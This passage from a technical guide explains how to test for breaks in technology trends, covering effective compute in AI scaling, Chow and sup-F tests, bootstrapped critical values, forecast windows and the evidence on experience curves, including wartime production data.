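The horizontal axis is now performance divided by a constant, so every model lies exactly on a line of slope b, however the technology changed.

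Analysts more often use one multiplier growth rate for a whole period, and the result depends on whether they update it. In the independent surge, c rises from 2 to 8 while compute keeps growing at g = 0.6. The algorithmic multiplier's growth rate, c/b, rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the growth rate of effective compute rises from 0.8 to 1.4. Dividing the 8 and 14 points a year by these rates gives a slope of 10 in both periods, which hides the break. If the analyst keeps the old multiplier growth rate of 0.2, the slope rises from 10 to 14/0.8 = 17.5 after the surge, and the break is visible.

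To detect a break in algorithmic progress, an analyst should therefore use raw compute, or a multiplier estimated from other evidence. A straight line against effective compute can still describe how far algorithms and compute together have advanced, but it cannot show that algorithmic progress was steady.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Controlled experiments provide a multiplier that does not depend on the scores under study. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. They wanted to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the improvements they tested together made training less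 than 10 times more efficient.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers, together with a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

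If this account is right, no single multiplier applies to a given year. Gundlach and colleagues take the mixture-of-experts design to double a modern transformer's efficiency at any scale. As developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute, the models' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore result from growing compute, in which case b and c are not separate quantities.

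Estimates based on actual AI systems are mostly higher, and very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues inferred about 3.5-fold progress a year from the growth of time horizon, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. Much of that range comes from b, because the Llama 3.1 models imply a lower return on compute than the two earlier generations, so algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Their estimate also rises to ninefold when they follow the models with the best algorithmic quality at each date rather than the most capable models.

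The table shows how these numbers affect the horizontal axis if training compute grows fivefold a year and performance rises by 10 points a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the fivefold rate for the most compute-intensive models.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Points per tenfold effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
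| Gundlach and colleagues, relative to an LSTM | 2.1× | 11× | 9.8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | 14× | 8.7 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 18× | 8.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 30× | 6.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 20× | 100× | 5.0 |

The same performance data give a slope of 9.8 or 5.0, depending on the multiplier. The estimates also cover different things. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues concern pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, whereas time horizon also reflects later training. Taking the multiplier for early years from one study and for recent years from another can easily create a break in the trend where the two estimates meet.

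### Compute used when the model runs

Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations a model uses to answer. This mattered less when models answered immediately. Reasoning models first work through a problem at length, and the same trained model can score higher with more inference compute. One model can therefore appear at several heights on a chart of scores against training compute.

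If z is the logarithm of inference compute per task and d is the gain from a tenfold increase in it, the formula becomes

y = a + b·x + d·z + c·t

If z is left out, the other terms absorb its effect. A one-off switch to longer reasoning raises the level of the line. If developers then keep increasing inference compute every year, the slope rises too, and c appears to have grown by d times the yearly growth of z. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance by as much as ten times more pre-training compute would. With b = 10, that would be a jump of 10 points with no increase in training compute.

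Attributing the whole jump to algorithmic progress would be misleading, because some of the compute has moved from training to use. The causes are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that within the same few months, inference compute grew, developers used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and models began producing reasoning text. A series that counts only pre-training compute omits both the inference compute and the reinforcement learning. The best remedy is to test old and new models at the same inference budget. Where that is impossible, the chart should at least give the cost per task beside each score.

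### A checklist for an input series

- State what the series counts, for whom, and which question it answers. For AI, say whether it includes experiments, reinforcement learning and inference.
- Give the units and the deflator, and describe any conversion from dollars to physical quantities.
- Publish the annual figures along with the cumulative ones.
- Explain how you estimated the starting stock, and repeat the fit with half and double that amount.
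- Justify the lag with evidence from outside the performance data.
- Mark every date on which the source, definition or method of estimation changed.
- Report raw compute beside effective compute, with the origin of the multiplier and the algorithm it takes as its reference.
- Flag stretches where the input barely grew, and label the points there with their dates.

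## Testing whether a break is real

Two lines always fit a set of measurements at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a break. The improvement has to be larger than random scatter would usually produce. An analyst can check this in six steps:

1. Draw the three plots: performance against time, performance against input, and input against time.
2. Fit one straight line to all the points and add up the squared residuals, which are the squared vertical distances from the line.
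3. Split the points at a candidate date, fit a separate line to each side, and add up the squared residuals again.
4. Compare the two sums, with an allowance for the extra parameters.
5. If the data suggested the date, demand a larger improvement to allow for the search.
6. See whether two lines would have forecast better than one on measurements that neither fit had used.

### The Chow test

The usual statistic for step 4 comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who proposed it in 1960. Let S₁ be the sum of squared residuals for one line and S₂ the sum for two. With n points and k parameters per line,

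F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit per extra parameter. The denominator is the scatter that remains around the two lines, divided by the number of points minus the number of parameters. Without a break, F is usually near 1.

Suppose there are 20 points, and each line has two parameters, a level and a slope. The squared residuals sum to 40 with one line and 25 with two. The numerator of F is (40 − 25)/2 = 7.5, the denominator is 25/(20 − 4) = 1.56, and F is 4.8. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.63 only 5% of the time and 4.8 only 2.3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a break, provided that someone chose the date without looking at the performance data, for example because a new factory opened then. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and have the same variance on both sides of the break.

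Fitting two separate lines allows both the level and the slope to change. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, calls this a full break. In a partial break, some coefficients stay the same, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate and helps when data are scarce. In the formula y = a + b·x + c·t, an analyst could let the return on input, b, change while holding c fixed, but this works only if input growth has varied enough to separate b from c. Hansen also describes breaks in variance, where only the scatter changes. The line can then still give good central forecasts, but the range around them must widen or narrow.

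### When the data chose the date

More often, someone notices a bend in a chart and then tests for a break there. That person has already searched the dates for a break, even if only by eye. Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that researchers calculate F at every possible date and take the largest value, but nobody knew how large that maximum would typically be without a break. Donald Andrews supplied the critical values in 1993, so the procedure is now called the Quandt–Andrews test, and its statistic is called sup-F.

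With 20 points and at least three on each side, there are 15 possible places for the break. If the 15 tests were independent and there were no real break, there would be a 54% chance that at least one exceeded its 5% critical value. Neighbouring splits share most of their points, so the true figure is lower but still far above 5%.

Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected and recalculated the original table with 100,000 simulations. For two parameters and a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, the 5% critical value is 11.72. The tabulated statistic is F multiplied by k, the number of parameters, so the critical value for F is half of that, 5.86. The table below converts other entries in the same way.

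| Dates searched | F needed at 10% | F needed at 5% | F needed at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The midpoint only | 2.31 | 2.99 | 4.62 |
| Middle 50% of the data | 4.55 | 5.39 | 7.31 |
| Middle 70% | 5.00 | 5.86 | 7.78 |
| Middle 90% | 5.54 | 6.40 | 8.29 |

An F of 4.8 is therefore significant if the break date was fixed in advance, but it falls below even the 10% critical value if the date was found by searching the middle 70% of the sample. The critical value rises as the search covers more of the sample.

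These values hold for very large samples. For a single known break date, the table gives 2.99, but the exact value for 20 points is 3.63, so the values for a searched date are probably also too low for 20 points. They also apply only to a single search. Repeating the test every month as new data arrive gives many more chances of a false alarm.

The date with the largest F is only an estimate and can easily be several data points away from the true break, particularly when the change in slope is small compared with the scatter. A sup-F test can also give a high value when the slope changes gradually, so a significant result does not establish that anything happened on a particular day.

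### Several breaks and segmented regression

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total of squared residuals, subject to a minimum length for each regime. Trying every combination of dates would be slow in a long series, so a computer can instead fit each possible segment once and then find the best way to join them. A series of 20 points has at most 210 segments. To choose the number of breaks, an analyst can start with one and test whether either regime contains another, continuing until no further break is significant. The critical value rises at each stage because there are more regimes to search.

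A short series can't support many breaks. Fitting three separate lines and two break dates to 20 points takes eight parameters, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter.

Segmented regression makes the lines meet at the break. This rules out a sudden jump and saves one parameter per break, so it suits a technology whose rate of progress changed but whose level did not. Analysts often choose the number of segments with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

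BIC = n·ln(S/n) + q·ln(n)

where S is the sum of squared residuals and q is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. The first term rewards a close fit and the second charges about 3.0 for each parameter when n is 20. In the example, one line scores 19.9. Two separate lines have five parameters if the break date counts as one, and they score 19.4. BIC thus favours the break by a hair, although the searched F-test does not support it. The criterion treats a break date as an ordinary parameter, but a date that can fall almost anywhere offers more opportunities to fit noise than one more slope does. A BIC difference of half a point is best treated as a tie.

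### Why the axis changes the test

A test can correctly find a break on one axis and none on the other. In the input surge from the worked example, the slope rises by 75% on the time axis but falls by only about 12% on the input axis. With the same number of points and the same scatter, a test could easily detect the first change and miss the second.

The critical values also depend on the axis. Hansen points out in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* (1998; journal version 2000) that the standard theory assumes a stationary regressor. The regressor is the horizontal variable, and it is stationary if its average and spread stay the same over time. If the regressor's behaviour changes, the distribution of sup-F changes too, and a test with standard critical values cannot distinguish a change in the relation from a change in the regressor.

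This is a serious problem for technology trends, because analysts use an input axis mainly to see what happens when input growth changes. If spending surged, an analyst could find a large F statistic when testing for a break against spending and conclude that the return on spending had changed, when the surge had only made the usual critical value wrong. A time axis has the same problem, because dates rise steadily and so are not stationary either.

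Hansen's solution is the fixed-regressor bootstrap, which simulates a critical value for the particular horizontal positions in the data:

1. Keep every date or input value exactly as it is.
2. Replace each performance value with random noise. If the scatter is uneven, multiply each random number by the residual at that point.
3. Run the full search for a break and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated maximums at least as large as the real one.

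Adding the original trend to the noise is unnecessary because both the one-line and the two-line fits would absorb it, leaving F unchanged. Hansen shows that the method remains valid in large samples when the regressor has shifts, trends or random-walk behaviour, and reports that it seems to work reasonably well in small ones. Georgiev, Harvey and colleagues have since studied sup-F tests for strongly persistent regressors, where each value stays close to the previous one. Cumulative production is an extreme example.

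The bootstrap does not correct errors in the input itself. Analysts know release dates almost exactly, but they often have to guess the compute used to train a model. Random errors in the horizontal variable make a fitted slope too flat, by the factor

variance of the true input / (variance of the true input + variance of the error)

Suppose compute estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of 1.6, and true compute grows by 0.6 a year on the same scale. The fitted slope is 95% of the correct one with five years of data but only 43% with one year, because the true values spread out much less in one year. A recent one-year regime would therefore seem to have less than half the old return on compute even if nothing had changed.

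The choice of axis can also change the order of the points. A break on a time axis separates earlier measurements from later ones, but a break on a training compute axis separates smaller training runs from larger ones, so a small model released last month is grouped with older models. An analyst who wants to know whether the return on compute changed at a certain date should split the data by date, then fit a line against compute to each part.

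### When errors accumulate

The Chow test assumes that the points scatter independently around a line, so the measurement after a bad year should be back near the trend. But many shocks to a technology last. When a factory finds a cheaper process, it keeps using it, so costs continue from their new level.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled this behaviour as a random walk with drift. In its simplest form, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant plus a random shock:

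yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ

The constant μ is the long-run trend, and each shock e permanently changes the level. The level therefore tends to move further from any fixed line over time. A run of good or bad shocks looks like a shift to faster or slower growth.

Suppose the logarithm of performance rises by an average of 0.10 a year, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.10. Average growth over ten years has a standard error of 0.10/√10 = 0.032, and the difference between two decades' averages has a standard error of 0.045. So a technology could easily grow at 0.10 a year in one decade and 0.15 in the next without any break in the underlying trend, even though the change would look like a clear kink on a chart.

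Such a kink would often appear highly significant in a Chow test on the levels. More frequent measurements make this worse, because the test counts every point as new evidence, so F tends to rise in proportion to the number of points. For a random walk, it is better to test the yearly changes. Their average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the random path in between no longer counts as evidence. In this example, the difference of 0.05 is only 1.1 standard errors. Growth in the second decade would have to reach about 0.19 a year to be two standard errors higher, even without an allowance for searching.

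Choosing a test can be hard because a real break, like a random walk, makes measurements drift away from a single line. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) counts tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends among the field's three major innovations of the preceding 15 years. But these tests need long series to work well, and AI capability data cover only a few years. Running the break test on both levels and changes is a sensible precaution. If a break is significant only in levels, the finding depends on the assumption that shocks fade.

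### What record-only data do

Many AI charts show only models that beat every earlier one. This tracks the best available performance well, but it violates the assumption of independent errors, because each record must be higher than the last. Lucky scores are also more likely to become records, so the plotted points tend to have positive errors.

Record-only data can also show faster progress just because companies release more models. Suppose the quality of models is constant, and test scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 5 models scores 1.16 above the true level on average, and the best of 20 scores 1.87 above it. Going from 5 releases a year to 20 therefore raises the yearly best by about 0.7 on average.

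Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check for such effects. One series contained only records, and another contained the main numbered models from three companies, whether or not they set a record. The other two gave the best performance for every day, one holding it flat until the next record and the other drawing a straight line between records. The last version prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

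Daily series are suitable for comparing forecast errors, which is how Epoch AI used them, but not for an ordinary Chow test. Copying each of the 20 points in the example 35 times to get 700 daily values would raise F from 4.8 to 209 without adding any new measurements.

### Checking forecasts on unseen data

A break that helps explain the past should also improve forecasts. An analyst can test this by fitting each candidate model using only the data available at an earlier date, then measuring its errors on later data.

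Epoch AI tested for a break using an expanding window. It fitted eight curves to the first few records, compared their forecasts with all later records, then added one more record to the fit and repeated the process. The candidates included a single line, a line with one possible break chosen by BIC, and several smoothly accelerating curves. The smooth curves are useful because a line with a break can outperform a single line simply by approximating a gradual bend.

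Epoch AI calculated the typical forecast error at several horizons, from the next release up to 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main horizon beforehand. It then removed one observation at a time to see whether the best curve changed. Any curve that beat the overall best in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the group of best performers. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is not a formal significance test. The forecasts also overlap, so one unusual model can raise the same curve's error in many of them.

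Forecast checks are least useful right after a suspected break, because there is hardly any later data to test forecasts against and a curve fitted to earlier data can't account for any break. The analyst has to rely at first on the break test and on independent evidence about causes, then return to the forecasts when more data is available.

### A scan on two axes

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a break search on two horizontal axes in *TasteVal*, a study of how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model under test described an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it on one graphics processor, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needed 20 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

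They fitted the logarithm of the multiplier for 17 leading models, released between June 2023 and September 2026, once against release date and once against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. At each release that left at least three models on either side, they fitted a separate line to each side and calculated F. They then got p-values by repeating the search on 3,000 artificial series, made by resampling the residuals from the single-line fit.

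| Measure and axis | Largest F | Bootstrap p-value | Doubling before | Doubling after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute multiplier, date | 26.5 | below 0.001 | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Compute multiplier, ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 | 15.7 ECI points | 4.6 ECI points |
| Final score relative to expert, date | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months | no separate trend |

The trend in the compute multiplier breaks at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, whether plotted against the date or ECI. The slope became 14.0/3.0 = 4.7 times as steep against the date and 15.7/4.6 = 3.4 times as steep against ECI. Since the slope against the date equals the slope against ECI times the growth rate of ECI, this implies that ECI grew about 4.7/3.4 = 1.4 times as fast after the break. A general speed-up in AI could therefore explain a small part of the change, but most of it came from models improving faster at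 this kind of research than they did overall.

ECI measures general capability rather than an input such as money or compute, so a break on this axis does not show that the return on money or compute changed. It shows only that the relation between experimental skill and general capability changed.

In the bottom row, the F of 7.2 is well above Andrews's 5% critical value of 5.86, so we would report a break if we relied on that value. But with only 17 models, 12% of the bootstrap series simulated without a break had an F at least that large. The same runs therefore show a sharp acceleration in the decline of the compute that models need, but no significant acceleration in the improvement of their final results.

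Some uncertainty remains about the main result. Only six models cover the two and a half years before GPT-5.2, and the 95% interval for the earlier doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the estimated break stayed at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and moved to GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Re-estimating the break date in every resample widens the interval for the later doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. The wider interval is the one to report, since the narrower one is calculated as if the break date were known.

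The robustness checks are reassuring. A break still appears in 82% of resamples without the two newest models, and in at least 91% under every other variation. But resampling residuals in random order assumes that they are independent. If progress is closer to a random walk, the true p-values are higher. A result with an F of 26.5 could remain significant after a much larger correction than one with an F of 14.5.

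### How fast a test can find a real acceleration

With real data, nobody knows for certain whether a break occurred, so Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress with a known acceleration and tried to detect it. In their example settings, 600 models appeared over ten years, with capability growing at about 0.55 units a year until 2027 and then twice as fast. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty. The detection method used only these scores to estimate the models' capabilities, then fitted two lines to the leading models and estimated the date of the break. It counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

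When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

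However, the method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. The rule looked only at the ratio of the two slopes, without asking how uncertain they were or allowing for the search over dates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has really accelerated, and the method would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. After an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration is

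0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 37%

An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely, and Ho and colleagues recommend using it that way. They suggest that sequential testing methods, which allow for repeated checks as data accumulate, could reduce the false alarms.

The two-to-three-month figure also depends on having many models. For evenly spaced points with independent errors, the standard error of a slope is roughly

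s·√12 / (L·√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scatter, n is the number of points and L is the length of the period in years. At a constant release rate, n grows with L, so doubling the length of the new regime cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8. If there are eight useful releases a year with a scatter of 3 points, the standard error is about 10 points a year after six months, 3.7 after one year and 1.3 after two. An acceleration from 8 to 14 points a year would be invisible at six months, suggestive at one year and obvious at two. This assumes that the old slope and the break date are known.

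### Which slope to extrapolate

Once a break seems likely, an analyst has to decide how much old data to use for a forecast. Fitting only data from after the break avoids mixing in an outdated slope, but the estimate may rest on very few points. The slope is more stable when fitted to the whole record, but it is biased if the break was real.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. They show that including some data from before the break can reduce the expected forecast error, even when the break is certain. A simple case shows why. Suppose the analyst estimates the trend by averaging quarterly changes with independent random variation of standard deviation s. There are n₂ changes since the break, which altered the average by δ. If the window also includes v changes from before the break,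 the expected squared error of the estimated trend is

[v·δ / (n₂ + v)]² + s² / (n₂ + v)

The first term is the bias from old data, and the second is the remaining noise. The sum is smallest when the share of old data in the window is

v / (n₂ + v) = s² / (2·n₂·δ²)

If this is 1 or more, using the whole record is best. The share of old data should therefore be larger when measurements are noisy, the break is small or the new regime is short.

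Suppose the rate of progress rises from 8 to 14 points a year, an increase of 1.5 points a quarter. Quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, and we have four years of data from before the break. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated yearly trend.

| Data used | Error one year after the break | Error three years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New regime only | 6.0 points a year | 3.5 |
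| New regime plus the best amount of old data | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Whole record | 5.5 | 4.1 |

One year after the break, the best window includes four quarters from before it, and even the whole record does better than the post-break data alone. Three years after the break, the best window includes only about two pre-break quarters, and the whole record is the worst choice.

In practice δ is unknown, and searching for the break date tends to exaggerate it, because the search picks the date at which the two sides differ most. This is another reason to extrapolate less than the full change in slope. Pesaran and Timmermann also consider choosing the window by its past forecast errors, and averaging the forecasts from several windows. Averaging is attractive when the evidence is weak because the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the break happened. If the old slope is 8, the new slope is 14,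 and there is no good reason to prefer either, a forecaster might use 11 as the central estimate and show 8 to 14 as the range.

If the input plot explains the break, the old data may not need to be discarded. After the input surge, b is still 10 and c is still 2, so measurements from both regimes can help estimate them. The future slope is b·g + c, where g is the expected growth of the input. A forecaster who expects spending growth to return from 1.2 to 0.6 should predict 8 points a year, even though every measurement since the break lies on a line that rises by 14 points a year.

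## Which axis has forecast better across many technologies

Experience curves have forecast costs slightly better than time trends in two large comparisons, but both comparisons gave them an advantage by using the true future production figures. Production also grew so steadily in most of these industries that the two methods gave similar forecasts. To test whether production causes costs to fall, researchers have had to study a period in which demand rose and fell for reasons other than cost.

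### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 chemical, hardware, energy and other technologies. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of unbroken annual data on production and inflation-adjusted cost per unit. All six formulas predict the logarithm of cost, but from different variables.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Forecasting performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
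| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Date | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair–Klepper–Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Date and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

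They tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology and each possible date, they fitted every formula to the earlier years, forecast all the later ones and recorded the difference between the logarithms of actual and predicted cost. After dropping the Nordhaus formula for its poor forecasts, they had 37,745 errors to compare.

Errors grow with the horizon, and forecasts made in neighbouring years tend to go wrong together, so a simple average would be misleading. Nagy and colleagues therefore modelled the typical size of an error as

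√|error| = intercept + slope × years ahead

with an adjustment to both numbers for each technology. The average intercepts of the five formulas lay between 0.16 and 0.19, and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper summarises the slope as 2.5% per year, which is easy to misread, because it refers to the square root of a logarithm and not to the cost. With an intercept of 0.17, a slope of 0.025 and base-10 logarithms, a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

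Forecast error depends much more on the technology than on the formula. If we keep the intercept at 0.17, the best and worst slopes among the formulas give ten-year errors of about a factor of 1.5 and 1.6. The slopes for individual technologies give errors ranging from a factor of 1.1 to 2.1. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Wright's lead over Moore was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula, which attributes lower costs to economies of scale, had significantly larger short-term errors than the other formulas. This suggests that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks. But annual production rarely fell much in these data, so they weren't a proper test of Goddard's idea. The Sinclair–Klepper–Cohen formula probably lost accuracy because its extra parameter made it easier to fit noise.

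The test also favored Wright's formula, which predicts cost from cumulative production, because it used the production that actually followed. A forecaster using the formula to find the cost in a particular year has to predict production as well, and any mistake in that prediction adds to the error. Moore's formula doesn't require this extra prediction because its only input is the date.

The near-tie follows from Sahal's identity because cumulative production grew so steadily. Nagy and colleagues note that their database had too few departures from exponential growth to show which formula would forecast better after a surge in production. They expected Moore's formula to fall behind over longer periods because some information technologies have improved at an accelerating percentage rate.

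### When uneven production growth helps a forecast

A line fitted to all past costs need not pass through the latest one, so forecasts from it can start with a jump. Lafond and colleagues avoided this in their test of 51 technologies by starting each forecast from the latest cost and modelling yearly changes:

change in log cost = −b × (change in log cumulative production) + random shock

Here b is the experience exponent, which earlier formulas called w. Each shock permanently shifts the level of cost, as in the random walks described above. Moore's formula predicts the same change every year. Using changes rather than levels had some statistical support, because in about half the cases a standard diagnostic indicated that the usual fit between levels of cost and cumulative production might be spurious.

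This model gives the expected size of a forecast error in advance. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, N the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and T the number of years ahead. For Moore's formula,

expected squared error = s² × (T + T²/N)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster because a wrong slope adds to the error every year. With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the terms are 10 and 20, so two thirds of the expected squared error comes from the second.

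For Wright's formula, let g₁ be the average past growth of log cumulative production, v the standard deviation of that growth, and g₂ its average future growth. Then

expected squared error = s² × [T + (T²/N) × g₂² / (g₁² + v²)]

If growth is steady and continues at the same rate, the last fraction equals 1 and the two formulas have the same expected error. Fluctuations in past growth make the fraction smaller because they make it easier to estimate how cost responds to production. If growth averages 0.10 a year before and after the forecast date, with a standard deviation of 0.02, Wright's typical ten-year error is 1% smaller than Moore's. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it is 18% smaller. This assumes that Wright's formula is correct and that the shocks are equally large under both formulas.

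Few of the 51 technologies had such uneven growth. In more than 40 of them, the standard deviation of growth was less than 30% of its average, so by this calculation the ten-year error would be less than 3% smaller. Primary magnesium is the most favourable case. Its cumulative production grew by 0.158 a year with a standard deviation of 0.211, which would make the error 24% smaller.

The hindcasts are consistent with the theory. Lafond and colleagues fitted each formula to six-year windows and again gave Wright's formula the true future production. Wright's errors were only slightly smaller than Moore's, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two formulas also tended to err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

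The same equation implies larger forecast errors when a government subsidy raises production growth well above its past rate. If growth was a steady 0.10 and rises to 0.30, the fraction becomes 9, and the typical ten-year error is 2.5 times as large as under continued steady growth. An experience curve can at least make a forecast that depends on the subsidy, but that forecast is much less certain than the curve's past record suggests.

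The choice of data probably favoured Wright as well. Most of the series came from published studies of experience curves, and authors are more likely to publish a curve that fits. Lafond and colleagues cite conflicting results from other studies. Alberth (2008) found experience curves far better than time trends. Magee and others (2016) found that costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This result favours the time axis, though patents may be a poor substitute for production.

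### Nordhaus's objection

An experience curve can forecast well even if production has no effect on cost. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that it is generally impossible to separate learning from other progress without further assumptions, and that the usual estimates of learning are too high.

His model contains the feedback described earlier, in which falling costs raise demand and so speed up production. If prices fall as fast as costs, cumulative production grows at

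g = (d + ε·c) / (1 − ε·b)

where b is the true effect of experience, c is other progress, d is demand growth unrelated to price, and ε is the response of purchases to price. Log cost falls by b·g + c a year, so an ordinary experience curve gives an exponent of b + c/g, which is too high by c/g whenever there is other progress.

In the earlier example, with b = 0.30, c = 0.03, d = 0.10 and ε = 1, cumulative production grows by 0.186 a year and costs fall by 0.086, so the measured exponent is 0.46. This implies a learning rate of 27%, compared with a true rate of 19%. If production had no effect on costs (b = 0), the measured exponent would still be 0.23 and the learning rate 15%. Costs would be falling for other reasons, and production would be growing partly because the product was getting cheaper.

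Adding a time trend to the regression can fix this, but only if production growth varies for reasons unrelated to c. In the same example, a discovery in another industry that doubles c raises production growth to 0.229 and the yearly fall in cost to 0.129. A line through the old and new points has a slope of 1.0, more than three times the true b. That slope measures how buyers respond to price, because the extra progress caused the extra production.

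Suppose instead that c stays at 0.03 and d doubles to 0.20. Costs again fall by 0.129 a year, but production growth rises to 0.329. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.30, which is the true b. To measure the effect of experience, an analyst therefore needs changes in demand that progress did not cause.

Overestimating b can lead to expensive mistakes. Some energy policy models select the cheapest mix of technologies over several decades and count future savings from learning as a benefit of producing more today. Nordhaus notes that if the learning rate is too high, these models understate the true cost of additional output and shift investment towards technologies whose costs only appear to fall quickly with cumulative production.

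### Why military demand is different

During the Second World War, demand changed greatly for reasons that had little to do with cost. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's study of war production. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Officials had listed price among 12 criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the War Production Board's list of March 1942 had only three, starting with speed of delivery, and left out price.

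Orders followed the needs of the battlefield, so ε in Nordhaus's model was close to zero. Charts in Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021) show War Department procurement levelling off in 1943–44 and falling in 1945, which weakened the link between cumulative production and the date.

The data only partly separated time from cumulative production. The correlation between the date and log cumulative production was still 81%, 59% and 86% in the study's three datasets, compared with more than 90% in an earlier study of the chemical industry. Demand may also have depended partly on cost, because the government could favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft and an efficient manufacturer could hope for further orders.

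### What the wartime data show

The first dataset contains monthly labour hours per unit for 124 aircraft series, five types of ship and 23 Ford products, mostly motor vehicles. The second matches official production figures for 523 products with early and late unit costs from a formerly classified handbook, which Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of contract price indices for branches of the War Department.

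Many of these products were already being made before the war, and the researchers estimated this earlier production for the second and third datasets. For aircraft, they estimated that manufacturers built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they set each model's starting stock at 20% of its wartime production. For the P-61 fighter, of which 680 were built, the starting stock was 136.

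The main regression takes the equation for changes in log cost given above and adds a constant, −c, for the time trend. The table shows the results from the 2020 working paper, with monthly rates in natural logarithms.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Growth of cumulative production per month | b without a time trend | b with a time trend | Share of fall due to time trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
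| Labour hours | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

In the labour data, for example, experience contributed 0.217 × 0.201 = 0.044 of the monthly fall of 0.066, and the time trend contributed the other 0.022. In their 2022 article, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe the two effects as important "in roughly similar proportions". This fairly summarises the three datasets together, but individually the time trend's share ranges from a third to three fifths.

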